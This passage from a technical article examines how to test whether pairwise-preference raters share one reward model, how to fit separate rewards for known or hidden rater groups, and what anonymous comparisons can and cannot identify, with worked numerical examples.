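The equation also holds approximately in the temperature model when all pairs are close. Suppose A and B choose the shorter answer 90% of the time, while C and D choose the more factual one 90% of the time, and the two criteria are unrelated. Then c_AB and c_CD are both 0.64, but c_AC and c_BD are 0. The left side, c_AB × c_CD, is 0.41 and the right side, c_AC × c_BD, is 0, so one shared reward can't explain the raters' choices. Copying between C and D would also break the equation, so the analyst has to rule that out separately.

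**Stable β.** This check needs neither shared nor repeated pairs if the raters' items overlap enough to estimate the reward. Taking the reward gaps from a fit that excludes the rater being checked avoids circularity. A β that falls as gaps grow suggests lapses of attention. For example, a flip rater with η = 0.9 appears to have β = 0.79 at a gap of 0.5 but only 0.36 at a gap of 6. The check needs a lot of data. Even with 60 answers on ideal pairs, splitting them in half gives each β a standard error of nearly 30%, so only large changes are detectable. Across subjects, a rater's β has to be compared with other raters' β, because each subject may have its own scale.

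**Agreement among low-reliability raters.** In the example with four raters, C and D agree 82% of the time, while two spammers answering at random would agree only half the time. If few raters share pairs, the analyst can fit a separate reward to half of the low-reliability raters and use it to predict the answers of the rest. This requires only overlapping items or informative features. If the predictions succeed, these raters have something in common, which may be a taste, a misconception or a habit such as clicking on the left.

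**Repeated answers.** Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give an exact formula for what repeated pairs reveal. For one pair of items, let m be a rater's margin, 2p − 1, let μ be the average margin in the crowd, and let τ be the margin's variance across raters, which they call persistent disagreement. Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Two independent answers from the same rater disagree with probability (1 − average of m²)/2. Subtracting gives

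disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = τ/2.

In both crowds in the next table, 70% of answers favour the short response.

| Crowd | Two raters disagree | One rater changes their answer | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose short, 30% always choose long | 42% | 0% | 0.84 |
| Everyone chooses short with probability 70% | 42% | 42% | 0 |

If twenty raters from each crowd answer the question twice, nobody in the first crowd changes their answer, and about eight in the second do. The question should be repeated long after it is first asked, because people may remember their first answers.

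A positive τ does not rule out a shared reward, because raters with different β values also have different margins. At a gap of 1, a half-and-half mixture of raters with β = 2 and β = 0.2 has a τ of 0.11. But if all raters share a reward and have β of at least zero, no two of their margins on a pair can have opposite signs, so τ can't exceed |μ|(1 − |μ|). When μ is 0.4, that limit is 0.24, so a τ of 0.84 proves that some raters really prefer the other item, but it doesn't show why they do.

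Saravanan and colleagues show that when raters must choose between two items, an even split could come from raters who all choose at random, from two firmly opposed halves, or from people who have no preference. Repeated answers reveal the opposed halves, and an option to abstain or declare a tie reveals the people without a preference. Their experiments use only simulated data that match their assumptions, including that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either item.

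### Separate rewards for groups of raters

If the checks fail and the analyst knows which group each rater belongs to, the simplest alternative is to fit one reward per group. Each rater's reliability then measures agreement with their own group, so the model no longer labels the three raters who value detail as adversaries.

However, comparisons do not put the groups' rewards on a common scale. If one group's reward gap is 2 and another's is −3, their average with weights of 70% and 30% is 0.5. Doubling the second group's rewards and halving its β values fits the data equally well but changes the average to −0.4. Fixing β at 1 for everyone sets a scale, but it gives more influence to groups whose members choose more consistently.

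If the groups are unknown, the analyst can infer them from raters who each answered several questions. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) compute each rater's net wins for each item, meaning how often the rater chose it minus how often the rater rejected it. They then cluster raters with similar net wins and fit a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. They prove that nearly all raters end up in the right cluster if there are enough comparisons, but the constants in the theorem are large. With two equal groups, 1,000 raters and 1,000 items, the theorem requires each rater to judge about two-thirds of the 499,500 pairs, and it still allows 14% of raters to be in the wrong cluster.

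Another method treats each rater's type as uncertain. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses expectation–maximisation to train a separate language model for each hidden type of rater. The algorithm uses all of a rater's answers to calculate the probability that the rater belongs to each type, then retrains each model with those probabilities as weights. Suppose two types are equally common, and each of a rater's answers has probability 0.7 under one type and 0.4 under the other. After one answer, the rater has a 64% probability of belonging to the first type. After five, the probability is 94%.

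One way to choose a single model for everyone is to minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best model. This protects minorities, but it depends on the scale of each group's estimated rewards. A group that answers erratically gets small estimated rewards and hence small regrets, so the rule may give it too little protection.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward models, which do not require raters to fall into distinct groups. Each rater has a personal set of weights on K reward functions that all raters share. With K = 1, the weight is β_k and the model is the temperature model. With K = 2, one function might represent brevity and the other factual detail, and a new rater needs only two weights. Any invertible linear mixing of the K functions, with a matching change in the weights, leaves every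 choice probability unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix K² numbers by convention, while the temperature model requires only one, for the scale. Comparisons alone do not determine which combination of the functions represents brevity.

### What anonymous comparisons can reveal about hidden types

Inferring groups of raters is much harder if the data don't show which answers came from the same person. Even unlimited anonymous data give only one number per pair, the overall share of raters who prefer the first item to the second.

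Under strong assumptions, these shares can still be enough to determine the rewards. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a crowd with exactly two types of rater, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. They prove that with at least five items, the shares determine both sets of rewards and the proportion of raters of each type, except for a set of parameter values with measure zero. Five items are needed because two sets of rewards and one proportion make 2(n − 1) + 1 unknowns, and n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each giving one equation. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine.

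Without the restriction to two types, the shares are not enough. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for a population in which each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and each person makes one comparison. If half the raters have weights θ and the other half −θ, the probability of preferring i to j is

½σ(θ · z) + ½σ(−θ · z) = ½,

where z is the difference between the items' features. The result is one half for every pair and every θ, so even infinitely many raters would not reveal what the two halves care about. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit. Without information about who gave each answer, no estimator that works by minimising an average loss over the data can consistently estimate how much reward gaps vary between raters.

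This problem can also arise when the two groups differ in size. Suppose 70% of raters follow a Bradley–Terry model that favours brevity, and 30% follow its exact opposite. The 30% who value detail cancel an equal number who value brevity, so the crowd produces the same shares as one in which 40% value brevity and 60% choose at random. The shares also match those of a crowd in which everyone values brevity but reports the wrong answer 30% of the time, which is the flip model with η = 0.7. The 70/30 and 40/60 crowds are both mixtures of two Bradley–Terry types, so they belong to the exceptions in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues. Although exactly opposed groups are exceptional in the mathematical sense, nearly opposed groups are quite plausible, and telling such crowds apart would take very large samples.

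Chidambaram and colleagues show that if each rater chooses the best of three responses instead of the better of two, one answer per rater is enough to identify the distribution of weights, provided the features vary enough. The theorem comes from earlier econometrics work by Fox and colleagues. The next table illustrates it with a short, a medium and a long response. For raters who care about length, the reward differs by 2 between one length and the next.

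| Choice | 70% brevity, 30% detail | 40% brevity, 60% random |
|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Medium over long | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Short over long | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Short as best of three | 61.2% | 54.7% |
| Medium as best of three | 11.7% | 24.7% |
| Long as best of three | 27.1% | 20.6% |

Raters with opposite tastes both tend to avoid the medium response, whereas raters who choose at random pick it a third of the time. Recording who gave each answer also distinguishes the two crowds. If each person compared the short and long responses twice, with independent errors, their two answers would match 96% of the time in the crowd with opposite tastes and 69% of the time in the crowd with random raters.
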